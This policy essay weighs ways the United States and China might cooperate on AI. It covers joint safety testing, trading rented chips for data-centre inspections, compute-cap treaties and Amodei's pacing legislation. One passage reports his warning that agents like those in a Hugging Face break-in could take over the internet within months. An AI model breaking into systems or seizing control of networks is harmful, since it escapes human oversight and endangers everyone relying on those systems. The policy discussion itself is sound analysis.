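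But the United States and its allies control most of that supply chain, and China is the main country they deny chips to. The Soviet Union helped enforce the nuclear rules as a fellow supplier, whereas China would join a chip agreement as a customer seeking certification and could reasonably see the agreement as a form of export control. Models with published weights offer a more equal basis for a deal, since Chinese companies lead in them. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, thinks the two countries' interests in overseeing the most capable of these models are converging. If so, they need to act before companies publish a dangerous model, because anyone can copy a published model within hours, whereas South Africa's test site stayed in place while governments argued about it.

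### Testing for safety without giving away an advantage

Two countries that run the same safety tests on their own models can compare the results without exchanging the models. They have to agree on what to look for, but not on how worried to be. The difficulty is that many safety methods are also useful for building better AI. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful.

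Bucknall and colleagues ask how much rivals would risk by doing such research together. They consider whether a joint project would:

1. push forward the most advanced AI capabilities in general;
2. help the rival catch up or get ahead;
3. reveal other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid;
4. give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

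They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Main worries | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware, and a partner may build in a way to fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | A country may bend the standards to its own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | Either side may use it to build stronger AI, or tamper with it | More difficult |
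| Evaluations of models | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability may improve it, and some tests involve secrets | More difficult |

A method that only confirms what a country has already declared reveals little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. To prevent hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

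These are reasoned judgements about broad areas, and the differences within an area are often larger than those between areas. Evaluations as a whole are in the harder group, but testing whether a model gives biased answers is fairly safe to do together. Although verification is in the easier group, designing security features for chips could require each side to reveal a lot about its hardware. Governments should therefore judge each project separately. Bucknall and colleagues also do not estimate how useful each kind of cooperation would be, and the safest projects may not be the most important.

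Verification research is still a good place to start, because it doesn't depend on a shared fear of AI. A government that expects its rival to cheat has even more reason to want good ways to detect cheating. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States develop such technology now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

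A more cautious approach is for each country to do its own safety work and share what it can. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest but vital. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Tests for dangerous hacking skills are more awkward to share, because a rival's engineers could also use them to measure how close they were to building a good cyberweapon.

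### Paying for one concession with another

In issue linkage, each side gives way on one matter to gain on another that it values more. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, is an example. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Eastern Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted the Soviet bloc to promise more respect for human rights and freer movement of people and information.

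Each side thought it was giving up little. Western governments had no plans to change the borders by force, and Soviet leaders expected to be able to ignore promises that were not legally binding. But dissidents could now cite those promises against their governments. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and the Soviet authorities arrested him the following February. The Act caused Soviet leaders more trouble than they had expected, though it did not bring down communism. The Chinese Communist Party therefore has good reason to check any American offer for similar risks.

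The United States and China already exchange concessions on different issues. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes their 2025 truce, in which Beijing guaranteed rare earth supplies and Washington reduced tariffs.

In one possible AI agreement, the United States would let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres that American cloud companies run outside China. In return, China would declare its largest domestic data centres and let inspectors count the chips in them.

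| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | Chinese dominance, and a large project it cannot see | American containment, and spies in its data centres |
| Gives | Access to advanced chips | A list of large data centres, open to inspection |
| Gains | A better idea of China's computing power | More computing power while its own chip industry grows |
| Likely opponents | Members of Congress and officials who want tighter export controls | The security ministry, and officials who want to stop relying on American chips |

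Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year of access benefits China by 10 units and harms the United States by 6, while a year of inspections benefits the United States by 9 and harms China by 7. If they trade access for inspections, each gains a net 3 units a year without changing its mind about AI.

The American concession gives Beijing more reason to comply if Chinese companies rent the chips than if Washington sells them upfront. If Washington sold five years' worth at once, Beijing could take delivery and then send the inspectors home, saving 7 a year and losing nothing. Washington can cut off access to rented chips. If that took a year, Beijing would save 7 once by cheating but lose 3 in every later year, so it would comply only if it expected the deal to last at least three more years. If Washington could cut off access within a month, three more months would be enough.

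Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how easing chip export controls might affect the American lead, although it does not include inspections in return. It compares strict enforcement of the controls with a deal-making approach in which Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. Its figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

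| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Access to foreign chips would more than triple China's computing power relative to America's if China's own chip industry does badly, but would increase it by only about two-thirds if the industry does well. Beijing would therefore offer the most for chips if it expected its industry to do badly, which is also when Washington would give up the largest part of its lead by allowing access.

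Chinese leaders have shown little interest in the H200 chips that Washington already allows Chinese companies to buy, so they seem to be counting on their own factories. Machines for making advanced chips might interest Beijing more, but Washington would be far less willing to allow their sale, because China could keep using them after a deal collapsed.

Opposition is also growing in Washington, which has just restricted the remote access that this exchange would restore. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says majorities in both parties probably support stronger export controls. Wiblin thinks these would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. They would help only if a president could later relax them, and Congress might write them into law to prevent that.

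Singer supports talks with China but thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. His concern is reasonable, because China could use the chips immediately and might not keep its promises. Inspections that Washington can check for itself are better than promises, but the extra chips would still make China's AI more powerful. In the threshold model, if access to the chips raised China's chance of winning a race from 30 percent to 40 percent, the perceived risk above which the United States would want to stop would fall from 5.2 percent to 3.8 percent. China, which had wanted restraint at any level of risk, would now want it only above about 1 percent. If China believed the risk was lower than that, the deal would have secured inspections but made a later limit on AI harder to reach.

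Washington could offer Beijing reassurance instead of chips. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Chinese leaders would have more room for caution if they believed the United States would not use AI to interfere in other countries. Unlike chips, reassurance would not make Chinese models stronger. But Beijing would have trouble believing such a promise, and an American president cannot promise that American newspapers, campaigners and companies will not challenge the Communist Party.

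### Limits on making AI more powerful

The most demanding proposals would slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. They rest on quite different assumptions about how frightened the two governments have to be.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes furthest. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 calculations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because developers could otherwise use them to build stronger models without exceeding the limit. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing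 council.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. The rule would make it hard to train a forbidden model in secret, while leaving it easy to train a small one without asking for approval.

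The draft acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's lead, cost the industry a lot of money and delay useful technology, perhaps for decades. It predicts that the treaty will work if a coalition led by the United States and China is very worried about superintelligence, but says this political will does not yet exist. It also says that countries could support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of war or mass unemployment. That is plausible for a country that expects to lose the race. But the United States would have to be frightened enough to give up its lead, and its president calls the danger a hoax.

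*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models came close to being able to cause a global threat. A network of national safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would decide which models were safe. A government that considers the danger remote could sign without expecting the limits ever to apply. The disagreement about the danger would return once a test suggested that the limits should apply. If the institutes declared an American model too dangerous to develop further, Washington would suspect the Chinese testers, and if the model were Chinese, Beijing would suspect the foreign ones.

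Dario Amodei's plan needs the least agreement with Beijing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic countries would then coordinate with each other and, third, with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible and each side could check compliance.

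In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation to put this into practice. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises the main measures:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
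- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

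His plan relies on an American lead instead of a shared fear. If the lead is seven months and Chinese companies do not slow down, two waits of 90 days would use up about six of those months, other things being equal. He therefore wants to keep export controls in place while seeking cooperation with China. As Rhodium Group describes the logic, if AI that improves itself is both powerful and dangerous, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too, and controls are a way to slow China without its consent.

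But controls also make that consent harder to get. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of measures to contain China. Chinese officials who already believed that American talk of safety was a cover for containment could now quote an American who wanted both safety and containment. The first two steps may work without those officials, but the third probably can't work unless Washington is willing to bargain over the controls.

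The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would also matter to Beijing, because a no would give Chinese leaders more reason to think that the American lead is meant partly to keep them behind, and not only to buy time.

### Whether small agreements get in the way

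People who want strict limits have reason to worry about modest agreements. A hotline or a joint statement lets leaders announce that they have dealt with AI, and the pressure on them to do more may fade. Public demand for a complete nuclear test ban weakened in a similar way after the partial ban of 1963, once American and Soviet tests had moved underground. The two countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

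Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* raises a different objection, that narrow deals between hostile governments probably won't be enough as AI advances. It argues that the two countries also need wide economic, cultural and scientific contact, which would show people on each side much more of what the other was doing than any treaty required it to reveal. This may be right, but a serious agreement would then have to wait until the whole relationship was repaired, which could take longer than AI development allows.

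Defenders of small agreements reply that these agreements create the contacts and knowledge that larger ones need. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from the American decision to share nuclear locks. Experts who had already worked with their counterparts could help when their governments later wanted to cooperate.

The history of nuclear testing supports this reply too. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because of doubts about how well anyone could measure them. In 1988 scientists from each country went to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty came into force two years later, helped by these joint measurements and by the new political climate under Gorbachev.

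A joint test of ways to count chips or measure training runs could serve a similar purpose for AI. A general promise to keep AI under human control gives experts much less to work with. The nuclear precedent was also slow, as the limit on underground explosions took effect 27 years after the first test ban.
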